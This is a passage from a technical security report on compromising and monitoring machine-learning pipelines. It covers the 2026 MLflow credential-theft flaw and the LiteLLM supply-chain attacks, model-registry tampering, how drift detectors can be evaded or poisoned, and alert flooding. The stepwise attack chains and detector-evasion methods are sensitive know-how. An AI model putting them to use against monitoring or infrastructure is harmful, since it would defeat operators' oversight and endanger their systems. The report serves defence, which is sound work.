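An insider who knows which tests the gate runs can look for a setting that weakens the model in a way those tests don't cover. If the gate tests the model only on altered images, for instance, the insider can lower its resistance to backdoors. The company can make this harder by having different people choose the settings and the tests, and by keeping some of the tests secret.

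## The 2026 attacks on MLflow and LiteLLM

In 2026, attackers targeted MLflow and LiteLLM, two open-source programs that hold many of the credentials an outsider would need to change a pipeline's settings, data or models. According to public accounts, the attackers stole credentials and computing time. The same access could have let them replace models or alter training data, but none of the accounts describes anyone doing so.

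### What the two programs hold

MLflow records a team's training experiments and includes a model registry. If the hypothetical bank used MLflow, the Monday training job would log its settings and scores there, and the serving system would check the registry to find which version of the fraud model to load. The model files usually sit in cloud storage, so the machine running MLflow needs credentials for it.

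LiteLLM accepts applications' requests to language models in one format and passes them on to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. Many companies run it as a gateway, a server that handles all their requests to language models. According to Microsoft (2026), a gateway may hold the providers' keys, a master key, the "virtual keys" it issues to teams, the login details for its database, and the settings that decide which model receives which request. Anyone who breaks into the gateway can therefore get the keys to every model account the company uses through it.

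### The MLflow flaw

The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, was in MLflow's webhooks. A webhook is a message that a server sends to a chosen web address when something happens, such as when a new model version is registered. MLflow's function for testing webhooks sends a trial message and returns the reply. By default, anyone who could reach the server could use it without logging in.

This was dangerous because cloud machines can get temporary credentials from a metadata service, which is at an internal address that outsiders can't reach. MLflow tried to block webhooks to internal addresses, but MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities, explains that it checked only the original address. An attack could go like this:

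1. The attacker registers a webhook that points to their own website, which passes the check.
2. The attacker asks MLflow to test the webhook.
3. The website replies with a redirect to the metadata service.
4. MLflow follows the redirect without checking the new address and returns the reply, which contains the credentials.

An attacker could also change which machine the website's name pointed to between the check and the request.

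The entry appeared on MITRE's list on 17 August 2026. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* cites the security firm watchTowr, which reported that attacks on cloud-hosted servers began within hours of the flaw receiving its number. On 19 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the vulnerability to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and urged federal agencies to fix it within two weeks. All MLflow versions before 3.15.0 were vulnerable.

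The scale of these attacks is unknown. SecurityWeek doesn't report how many servers were exposed or how many credentials were stolen. Its figure of more than 60 million MLflow downloads a month doesn't measure exposure, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly and many MLflow servers can't be reached from the internet.

MITRE's entry rates the flaw's effect on confidentiality as high and its effect on integrity as low, because the flaw mainly let attackers read data. The stolen credentials' permissions determined what attackers could change afterwards. They could replace the fraud model if the bank's MLflow machine had write access to the model storage, but could only copy it if the machine had read-only access.

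A company could have prevented the attack by keeping the server off the public internet or requiring a login for every function. Amazon's newer metadata service also blocks this route, because callers must first get a session token using a type of request that a redirect can't produce.

Charts of the fraud model's performance would not have shown the theft, since it leaves the model unchanged. The cloud provider's access log is more useful because it can show the machine's credentials being used from an address outside the company, which probably means they were stolen.

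### Three separate LiteLLM attacks

Attackers compromised LiteLLM software in at least three incidents in 2026. They published malicious versions in two of them and broke into a running gateway in a third.

| Incident | How the attackers got in | What they compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Stolen credentials for PyPI, the public Python repository | Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| Reported by Microsoft in August | Probably known flaws in a gateway exposed to the internet | One running gateway |
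| 21 October | A leaked key and stolen GitHub tokens | Version 1.107.0 |

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that its developers suspected the March attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner they ran in their build process. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and says that a tampered copy of the scanner gave the group LiteLLM's PyPI credentials. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the official release process.

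Accounts differ on how long those versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but Snyk puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC and PyPI's block about three hours later, at about 13:38. LiteLLM's advice to users covers installations up to 16:00, and a company checking its own records should use that longer period.

The intrusion Microsoft described in August is the best documented of the three thefts, because Microsoft had records of the attackers' commands. The attackers read the keys and passwords in the gateway's memory and sent them to their own server. They installed cryptocurrency-mining software and removed other criminals' miners. Then they used the stolen database login to copy the gateway's tables of model settings and virtual keys.

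### From a leaked key to an official release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a file containing a master key in a public GitHub repository. The key belonged to an experimental platform on which AI agents proposed code changes. The developers quickly noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

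An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform stored a GitHub access token so its agents could submit proposals. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights, far more than the agents needed. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker did not have to confirm sensitive changes with a second device.

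That evening, the attacker added code to temporary branches of two internal repositories. The code made LiteLLM's automated build system send out the secrets it held, including two engineers' tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the attacker deleted the records of both build runs minutes later.

To publish a malicious version, the attacker had to make the release system fetch its code from a different repository, named "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". They first tried to get this change approved in the normal way. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. They then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

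Normally, an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The stricter rule might not have helped because, as Wang points out, the owner's token would have let the attacker remove it. Wang suspects that the attacker used separate accounts to make the activity look ordinary in the logs.

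| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | Attacker overrides the restriction and changes the release system |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images, which package LiteLLM ready to run, appear in two registries |
| 11:53 | Attacker begins deleting the release records |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security firm Upwind reports the attack |
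| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images |

The malicious version was thus available for about 1 hour 45 minutes on PyPI and up to 2 hours 35 minutes as a container image. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, cites an estimate by the security firm Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. That figure includes copies made by mirror sites and automated build systems, so it isn't the number of infected machines. If the download rate was steady, about three quarters of the downloads came after Upwind's report.

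LiteLLM could have stopped the release if it had reacted to the change in its protection rules, which happened at least half an hour before publication. But this was between three and four in the morning in California, and later that morning the company had to wake the people who could remove the images, so an alert alone might have gone unread. An automatic pause on releases after any such change would have worked better, provided the owner's GitHub account couldn't cancel it.

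LiteLLM initially thought that the GitHub tokens were stolen from the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. PyTorchKR repeated this explanation but noted that the investigation was unfinished. On 23 October, Wang attributed the theft to the leaked master key instead.

### What the October version collected

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three files added to the package. Python loads two of them whenever it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. A training job on the same machine would therefore have run the malicious code. Python's package installer, pip, would also have run it, so users who tried to install a clean version could trigger the theft again.

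The code searched for cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and the providers' keys in LiteLLM's database. PyTorchKR's list also includes Hugging Face tokens, and a thief could use one with write permission to replace a company's published models. On Linux and macOS, a second component contacted the attacker's server every hour for more code to run, so infected machines may have run code that was not in the published files.

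Victims can't easily find out what the attacker took, because the code encrypted the data before sending it. A company that recorded its network traffic could see that data had left, but couldn't read it. LiteLLM advised users to assume that the attacker had every secret the machine could access.

The losses at LiteLLM itself are clearer. Wang confirms that the attacker stole the three GitHub tokens and tokens for several other internal systems, and in those systems mostly searched for keys to language-model services. The published analyses describe what the code was built to collect from LiteLLM's users, but not how many people lost credentials or what the thieves did with them.

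### What the thieves could have done with a model registry

Someone with stolen credentials can tamper with a registry in two ways. If they can edit the registry, they can register their own model and mark it as the approved version. The registry's history records the time of this change and the account that made it. If they can write to the storage behind the registry, they can overwrite the approved file without changing its registry entry. The registry still shows the same version number, approver and test scores, but the bank's serving system loads a different model.

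An overwritten model file can run an attacker's code as well as give wrong answers, because some common formats for saving models, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. An attacker could use such a file to get from the model storage onto the machine that scores live payments.

The bank can detect an overwritten file by comparing its hash with one recorded at approval. The recorded hash has to be stored where the thief can't write, or they could change both the file and the hash.

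An attacker with administrator access to a LiteLLM gateway could replace a model without touching any file, by changing the settings so that requests for one model go to another. If a company uses a language model to label its training data, the attacker could degrade the labels this way. This is an inference from what the gateway controls, and no public account of the 2026 attacks describes it.

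The best evidence that such access can be used to harm a model comes from the 2025 tests of poisoning on commercial platforms by IBM's X-Force team, described in the first section. The team assumed that the attacker already had valid credentials, which is what the attacks on MLflow and LiteLLM provided. The tests don't show that any attacker has actually used stolen credentials this way.

Other intruders have used similar access to make money. The ShadowRay campaign targeted Ray, an open-source program that spreads computing jobs such as model training across many machines. Ray's job interface did not require a login by default, and its developers expected companies to run it only on a trusted network. Anyone who could reach an exposed server could run any command on it and access the models and data its jobs were using. The known intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

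Microsoft found similar attacks on two other systems. On a server running Kestra, which runs sequences of automated tasks, intruders created their own workflow, looked for secrets in neighbouring containers and installed a cryptocurrency miner. In RAGFlow, which lets language models search a company's documents, intruders changed the application's code to copy each new provider key entered. Microsoft does not report that this change altered any answers.

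This pattern makes sense because a thief can use or sell a provider's key and stolen computing time immediately, whereas a weakened fraud model is useful only to someone who plans to commit that fraud. The pattern may also partly reflect what gets detected, since mining is easier to notice than a replaced model.

### What a signature proves

Software developers sign their releases so that users can detect a forged or altered file. The release system computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. The check does not establish whether the file is harmless or whether the person who started the release had permission to do so.

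After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images with Cosign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, which lets an approved release process upload packages to PyPI without a permanent password. These measures address the March attack well because an outside attacker no longer has a stored PyPI password to steal and can't produce LiteLLM's signature on an image.

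In October, LiteLLM's own release system released the malicious version for the attacker. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the signature and origin therefore looked correct. Verifying both would have made users more confident in installing the malicious version than if they had checked nothing.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and in November switched to what Sigstore calls keyless signing. The release system proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, signs the file with a temporary key and discards the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. This leaves no stored key to steal, and the log can reveal releases that the developers didn't expect. Keyless signing would not have blocked the October release either, since the genuine release system would have received a genuine certificate.

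Provenance, a record of how a file was built, gives the user more to check. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from OpenSSF, defines levels of trustworthiness for this record. At the first level, the build process produces the record. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. The third also isolates builds, so one build can't influence another and the commands in a build can't reach the signing key.

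A provenance record could have exposed the October release if it named the repository that supplied the code and users compared that name with the one they expected. A program would be less likely than a person to overlook the single hyphen in "Berri-AI". However, the attacker had changed LiteLLM's real release repository to fetch code from the false one, so a record that named only the release repository would have been accurate and looked normal.

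Comparing the release with the public source code is a stronger check. Singh did this file by file and found that the source package on PyPI matched a public version of the code except for five edited files. Four of the edits also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. The fifth added one line that configured the build tool to include a folder named "cook", which was not in the public code. A company that automates this comparison has to allow for the harmless edits. It should also compare the finished packages, because the source package contained the added line but not the malicious files.

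The bank can also sign its own models. If the approval gate signs each model with a key that isn't stored on the MLflow machine, and the serving system rejects unsigned files, a thief with storage credentials can't substitute a model that the gate hasn't signed. They could still restore an older, weaker version, because its signature remains valid. To prevent this, the gate also has to sign a dated statement of which version is currently approved, and the serving system has to check the date.

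### Isolation, expiring credentials and slower updates

Build isolation means running each build step separately, with access only to what it needs. A vulnerability scanner, for example, does not need the password for publishing a package. Build isolation would probably have stopped the March attack, and LiteLLM introduced it afterwards. In October, the attacker got further secrets from the build system by running code on temporary branches. A rule that gives secrets only to reviewed code would have made that harder, though the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch off this rule too.

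Credentials that expire would have helped earlier in the attack. The attacker entered with a key that had been public in May and still worked in October. A key that lasted a day would have been useless by then, even though somebody had forgotten to cancel it. The owner's token also worked for at least 11 days after the theft. If the agents had instead used a token that could only propose changes, the attacker would have gained very little from stealing it.

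Users of LiteLLM could still control when they installed a new version. Cornelißen recommends pinning, which means listing the exact version and hash of every package, and identifying container images by hash instead of by a label such as "latest". In the October attack, the attackers moved that label to a malicious image, so anyone who used it to start a container in those hours got the malware. LiteLLM's developers had pinned the packages in their official container image, so the March attack didn't affect it.

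A pinned version protects a company only until it updates, so Cornelißen also suggests waiting a few days before using a new release. Even a one-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. Waiting doesn't require the company to detect anything, and security firms such as Upwind examine new packages whether or not a production system has failed.

Attackers began using the MLflow flaw within hours, so a company that delayed every update by three days would have stayed exposed during the first wave. A company can delay only routine updates and install urgent security fixes at once, but an attacker who controls a release process can label a malicious version as an urgent fix. Keeping servers such as MLflow off the public internet gives the company time to compare a fix with its public source code before installing it.

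## Gradual changes that drift detectors miss

A slow change in the incoming data can make a model unreliable even when every file, setting and signature is still correct. Drift detectors are meant to catch such changes, but most only compare a recent batch of data with an earlier one, and an attacker who knows which batches they compare can sometimes keep the two alike. The evidence for this comes from theory and experiments, and no attack of this kind on a deployed model's drift detector seems to have become public.

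### How a drift detector works

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical example, Amazon's commercial service of the same name. The server running the model saves every request and answer, and a background program uploads them to cloud storage in hourly folders. Every hour, an analysis job summarises the new records and compares the summary with a baseline, normally taken from the training data. If the difference is above a threshold, the service alerts the operators, who can then retrain the model, return to an earlier version or repair the data.

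One built-in test checks whether the average of a feature has moved by more than a chosen distance, *ε*. Another finds the bar where two histograms differ most. Both allow for the number of records, so a handful of odd payments doesn't cause an alert. They also ignore any change smaller than *ε*, however many records show it. The service can also rank the features by their influence on the model's answers. It scores how closely this ranking matches the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and raises an alert if the score falls below 0.9.

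None of these checks requires the true answers. To measure accuracy, the customer has to attach an identifier to each request and later upload the true answer under the same identifier. In one lending example, the monitor detected a change in the inputs after a lender made applicants' age optional. In another, interest rates fell and people could afford larger loans, so a model trained at the old rates would reject too many applicants. The alert in that case came from a change in the F score, which combines precision and recall and can't be computed without true answers.

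### What teams measure

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Barnett and colleagues reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 from other sources, such as company blogs. To detect changes in input data, 19 of the 136 use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, and 9 use the population stability index. To monitor model performance, 28 measure accuracy against labels, the true answers. These figures describe what people write about, so they are only a rough guide to what companies do. The non-academic sources mention a shortage of labels almost three times as often as the academic ones, and the reviewers suggest that academics often assume labels are available.

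In another review, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) examined 94 studies and found that monitoring is often improvised. According to the review, engineers typically choose alert rules by their own judgment, such as a limit of ten percent on changes in the share of premium accounts, and record them in chat messages or personal notes. The researchers also warn that many shifts are harmless and that some failures cause no detectable shift.

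Checking each feature separately also misses changes in how features occur together, as Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*. Suppose 10% of a bank's payments are large and 10% come from new devices, and the two are unrelated, so 1% of payments are both. If every large payment now comes from a new device, the share that are both rises to 10%, but neither feature's histogram changes.

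### How a slow change stays below the threshold

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved. An engineer divides the values of a feature, or the model's scores, into bins. If *q* is the share of earlier records in a bin and *p* the share of recent ones, then

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

with the sum taken over all bins. The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different bins can't cancel out. Identical distributions give 0. By custom, many teams treat 0.2 as the level for an alarm.

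Suppose that half of the payments are below €50 and half above, and that the share below €50 then rises by one percentage point a day for 30 days, to 80%. On the last day, the comparison with the day before gives

0.01 × ln(0.80 / 0.79) + (−0.01) × ln(0.20 / 0.21) ≈ 0.0006

This is the highest value that the daily comparison ever reaches. Comparing the last day with day 0 gives

0.30 × ln(0.80 / 0.50) + (−0.30) × ln(0.20 / 0.50) ≈ 0.42

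A detector that keeps day 0 as its reference window passes 0.2 on day 22. One that always looks back a week reaches only 0.027, and one that looks back two weeks reaches 0.10.

Lowering the threshold helps only if there is enough data. With 5,000 payments a day, chance produces an average PSI of about 0.0004 between two days with the same underlying distribution, which is as large as the real change on the first day. With a million payments a day, chance produces only about 0.000002, so the bank could detect the daily step. But its alarm would also go off for small differences between Friday and Saturday spending, and staff stop reading alarms when they get too many.

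### Changes that no threshold can catch

A slow, steady change still leaves a small difference between yesterday's data and today's. But in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2025), Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer show how to construct data streams that drift without leaving any difference between the windows a detector compares.

The construction mixes two different distributions, *P* and *Q*. At time *t*, a share *f*(*t*) of the data comes from *P* and the rest from *Q*:

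*D*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) × *P* + (1 − *f*(*t*)) × *Q*

The data drift whenever *f* changes, but a detector that compares two windows uses only the total contents of each. If the average of *f* is the same in both windows, they contain the same mix, and there is no difference to detect. The stream therefore escapes detection if the averages match in every pair of windows that the detector compares.

Suppose a bank compares the latest seven days with a fixed reference window in which 10% of payments were gift-card purchases every day. Later, these purchases make up 70% of payments on Mondays and none on other days, and every day has the same number of payments. Every seven-day window contains exactly one Monday, so the weekly share is still 10% and the PSI is 0. Comparing a single Monday with the reference window would give a PSI of about 1.8.

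The bank can't fix this by choosing a better threshold, because the difference between the windows is zero apart from chance. If it lowers the threshold far enough to get an alarm, it will get alarms just as often when nothing has changed. Replacing the PSI with another measure doesn't help either, since any sensible measure of distance gives zero for two identical mixes.

Which patterns escape depends on the reference window:

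- If two windows of equal length move forward together, a pattern escapes if it repeats once per window length.
- If the reference window is fixed, the pattern has to repeat once per length of the recent window, and its average has to match the reference.
- If the reference window keeps growing, the data can vary only during the initial reference period and must then stay constant at the same average.

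Hinder and colleagues also prove the converse, that the detector will find every drift if only a constant *f* satisfies the condition, provided it has unlimited data and a true measure of distance. For a finite stream, they write the condition as a set of linear equations, one for each pair of windows, and solve them to get the share of *P* at each point.

They tested this on artificial streams of 1,000 records, with a recent window of 100, and repeated every test 500 times. Each detector used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general measure of the distance between two samples. All the streams in the table drifted. "Missed" means that in at least 90% of runs the detector never obtained a *p*-value below 0.2, so even a very lenient threshold would have given no alarm.

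| Stream | Fixed reference of 100 | Fixed reference of 150 | Growing reference, from 100 | Growing reference, from 150 | Two moving windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Varies for 100 records, then constant | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Varies for 150 records, then constant | Detected | Missed | Detected | Missed | Detected |
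| Varies for 100 records, then repeats | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Varies for 150 records, then repeats | Detected | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |

No single detector caught all five streams, but a fixed reference of 150 records and a pair of moving windows would together have caught them all. An attacker who knew about both could still evade them with a pattern that repeats every 50 records, because 50 divides evenly into 100 and 150.

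Most outsiders lack the knowledge and access for this attack, which requires knowing the window lengths and closely controlling the mix. A fraudster, for example, can add payments but can't stop other customers from making theirs. Hinder and colleagues also say that such streams may be numerically unstable. Still, some window lengths are easy to guess. Activity at many businesses follows a weekly pattern, so comparing whole weeks avoids false alarms at weekends. In the researchers' example of a water network, one-day windows flagged weekends, while one-week windows mainly detected the leak. But comparing whole weeks also hides any weekly pattern that an attacker adds.

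A detector that processes data in batches is easier to evade, since anything can change within a batch as long as the batch as a whole looks normal. An hourly monitor such as SageMaker's can't detect a ten-minute burst if the rest of the hour balances it out. Hinder and colleagues say that this kind of attack doesn't work on detectors that look for any change inside a single window.

### Attackers who study the model first

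An attacker whose inputs look normal doesn't need to time them carefully. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that detectors without labels can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers when the inputs stay the same. Fraudsters have a reason to cause this change by making their payments resemble legitimate ones.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, simulated an attacker who sends test cases to a classifier and notes which ones it accepts. The attacker then trains an imitation of the classifier, discards the cases that the imitation classifies with low confidence, and generates many variations of the rest. In each stream of 20,000 records, probing began at record 1,000 and the main attack at record 10,000.

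MD3, one of the defences tested, is a detector that needs no labels to raise an alarm. The classifier consists of 50 small models, and MD3 counts the cases on which they disagree. A sudden increase suggests that the data have changed in a way that affects the classifier. But the attacker had removed uncertain cases, so the count hardly changed.

Their own method trains two models on separate halves of the features, one that gives the answers and one that stays hidden. An attacker can probe the visible model to learn how to fool it but gets no information about the hidden one, so successful attacks tend to make the two models disagree. The method keeps a running average of the disagreement and flags a possible attack when the average is more than three standard deviations from its normal level. People label 500 records only after a flag, to confirm the attack and retrain both models.

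The table gives accuracy over each whole stream. In the last column, the system received every true answer immediately, which is unrealistic but shows the best accuracy one could hope for.

| Data | No detector | MD3 | Hidden second model | All labels at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
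| Phishing and genuine web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

The MD3 drift detector missed the attack on all four datasets. The hidden model detected it on all four, using labels for only 2.5% of the records. A version that kept the same feature split after retraining needed labels for up to 5%.

However, these conditions favoured the hidden model. Half of the records were malicious and the attack began abruptly, whereas a fraud campaign may affect one payment in thousands. The method also assumes that people can label 500 records immediately on request, and that each half of the features is enough for accurate predictions by itself, which may not be true of the bank's payment data.

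### Teaching a detector that the attack is normal

Some detectors regularly relearn what is normal from recent data. An attacker can poison them much as they would poison a spam filter that learns from user reports. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured the effect of such poisoning on a detector for computer networks.

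The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. It learned four patterns from a week of traffic and flagged traffic in the following week that those patterns didn't explain. The data came from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes, and included one measurement every five minutes.

The attacker wanted to flood one route through the network without triggering an alarm. In the week before the flood, they sent irregular amounts of junk traffic along that route. PCA derives its patterns from variation in the traffic, so the patterns shifted to include the route, and the later flood looked similar to the earlier traffic. The most effective version added more junk when the link was already busy.

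On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the poisoned route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection. Each time the detector was retrained, it learned the previous week's junk traffic as normal, so the next increase started from a higher level. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* similarly reports that slow poisoning needs much less junk traffic and only moderately more time.

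Letting PCA learn more patterns did not protect the detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaced PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme measurements. This made the detector resistant to the poisoning and reduced false alarms during poisoning attempts.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives mathematical limits on poisoning a simpler type of detector, which measures how far new data lie from the centre of past data. An unrestricted attacker can poison it effectively, but suitable constraints can make this arbitrarily difficult. One condition in the analysis is how much of the traffic the attacker controls, so the bank could limit how far any one customer's payments can move its reference data.

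### Tests on malware detectors in 2026

Two recent studies tested whether disguised malware can fool a classifier without triggering a drift detector. They reached somewhat different conclusions, partly because they used different kinds of detector.

In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) gave the attacker full access to a classifier with more than 95% accuracy. The attack changes the features of malware so that the classifier accepts it, but penalizes moving too far from the original. They then compared the classifier's scores for the original and altered malware.

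With very small changes, the PSI was 0.0025 without a penalty and 0.0008 with a penalty on the ordinary distance between the old and new features. A penalty based on MMD, also meant to keep the altered malware similar, instead raised the PSI to as much as 0.067. A PSI alarm set at 0.2 would have missed every version, although another of the study's drift measures detected the one with the MMD penalty.

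Larger changes fooled the classifier more often but also caused more drift, so an attacker has to balance the two. The low figures therefore don't mean that an attacker can escape both systems at will. The researchers also changed lists of numbers rather than working programs, and a real attacker has to keep the malware running.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks under stricter conditions. The attacker knew only 10% of the training data and could increase features but not decrease them. In one of the two datasets, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features without risking damage to the file. The defender used a drift detector to rank individual programs, and in most experiments people inspected the 500 strangest. To succeed, the malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of those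 500.

One of the two detectors they tested, CADE, uses a neural network to place similar programs close together. If *d* is a program's distance from the centre of a class, *m* the median distance for that class and *b* a constant, its anomaly score is

|*d* − *m*| / (*b* × *m*)

The program's final score is the lower of its scores for the two classes, harmless and malicious. Malware can cross the classifier's boundary and still be far from typical harmless software, so evading the classifier doesn't automatically mean evading the drift detector. The study found cases in which attacks that worked on the classifier worked poorly on the drift detectors. A company therefore gets some benefit from a detector that judges individual records and works differently from its main model, provided the company has people to inspect the records it flags.

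### Errors that build up before the labels arrive

When a drift detector misses a change, the model keeps making mistakes until someone has enough correct labels to notice. If performance declines slowly, each week of delay does more harm than the week before.

Suppose that 1,000 frauds happen each week, that the share a bank's detector catches (its recall) falls by 1 percentage point every week, and that the bank investigates once recall is down by 5 points. The detector misses 10 extra frauds in the first week, 20 in the second, and 50 in the fifth. If labels arrived immediately, the bank would investigate after five weeks and 150 extra missed frauds. If final labels arrive six weeks late, the bank doesn't get the figure for week 5 until the end of week 11, when the detector has missed 660 extra frauds and recall is down by 11 points.

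Retraining in the meantime may not help, because the new training data may count some of the missed frauds as legitimate payments.

### Fixed references, random checks and faster labels

Keeping a fixed reference window is the simplest defence against a slow change. In the PSI example, it raised the signal from 0.0006 for a daily comparison to 0.42. But legitimate changes also add up, so after a year nearly every comparison may exceed the threshold. The bank then has to choose a new reference, which will include the effects of any attack already under way.

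Automatic retraining can cause the same problem unnoticed. If the bank retrains every Monday and takes a new baseline from the latest week of data, its supposedly fixed baseline moves every week. The bank should also keep older baselines, for example from last month and last year, and have someone approve each replacement after reviewing the total change since the oldest one.

To catch a pattern like the Monday gift cards, which a fixed reference misses, the bank can compare windows whose lengths it chooses at random after the data have arrived. In a five-day window, gift cards would make up either 14% of purchases or none, instead of the usual 10%. An attacker can't balance a pattern over windows of every length, because only a constant mix has the same average in all of them.

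This follows from the mathematics, but Hinder and colleagues did not test random windows. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of 100 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%. The bank would have to make each check stricter, and would then need more data to detect a change of the same size. Random windows also do not help when fraudulent payments look just like legitimate ones.

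The bank can detect that kind of change only by comparing predictions with true answers, so it also needs a small, steady supply of cases that it labels quickly. It could ring a random selection of customers each day and ask whether they made a particular payment. But to notice a fall in recall from 80% to 75%, the bank needs about 250 known frauds, because chance typically moves recall measured on that many by 2.5 points. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it would have to check about 250,000 random payments to find them.

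The bank can reduce this number by checking suspicious payments at a higher rate than others. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's tests, 10% of the records were malicious and the system could label only a tenth of the records it collected after an alarm. Random selection gave a retraining set that was 10% malicious. Prioritizing records on which the two models disagreed raised this to 43%, and the resulting system's F score rose from 0.72 to 0.86. If a tenth of the payments the bank checked were frauds, it would need only about 2,500 checks.

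The bank would have to correct its recall estimate for the uneven selection. It should still choose some payments at random, because an attacker may have learned to avoid whatever looks suspicious. If even an imperfect sample gave reliable figures after one week rather than six, the bank in the example above would act after 210 extra missed frauds instead of 660.

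## False alarms and forged logs

An attacker can defeat monitoring with false alarms as well as with slow changes to the data, which may raise no alarm. A flood of false alarms can keep staff from reaching a real one, and a single convincing false alarm can lead a person or an automatic system to "repair" something that works. Researchers have demonstrated harmful repairs in experiments, but no public report seems to describe an attacker using false alarms against a deployed model.

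Suppose a team can examine five alerts a day and receives five false ones and one real one. If it picks at random, it has a 5/6, or 83%, chance of examining the real one. An attacker who sets off another 45 false alerts raises the total to 51 and cuts that chance to 5/51, or about 10%. Even if the real alert recurred every day, the team would have only about an even chance of examining it within a week.

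The attacker may not have to keep up the flood of false alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists blanket suppression rules among the ways overloaded analysts cope. Once a team has suppressed a type of alert, the attacker can stop the flood and do whatever that alert would have revealed. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

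### Alert fatigue in security centres

The best measurements come from security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible intrusions. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts received between 2018 and 2022 by one such centre, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre had nine staff and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. Another 49% correctly matched a rule but had a harmless explanation, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed.

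Failed attacks matter here because anyone on the internet can scan a server or guess passwords with little effort, and each attempt may add an alert to the queue. The figures don't show whether any of these attackers wanted to distract the analysts. They also come from a single research centre with an unusually open network, where a router has handled some of the alerts automatically since 2020. Overload doesn't explain every missed attack either, since the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in those years.

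*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect people's judgement. Its 51 participants, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists, decided which simulated login alarms to pass on to a senior analyst. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86%. The 86% group took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of the alarms they escalated were real, compared with 80% in the 50% group. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the real alarms they recognised.

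Flooding could still do harm despite this result, because much of the damage in a real flood comes from alerts that nobody opens. Every participant had to judge about 50 alarms in under an hour, so the experiment tested a higher share of false alarms but not an unmanageable number of them.

### How far this applies to model monitoring

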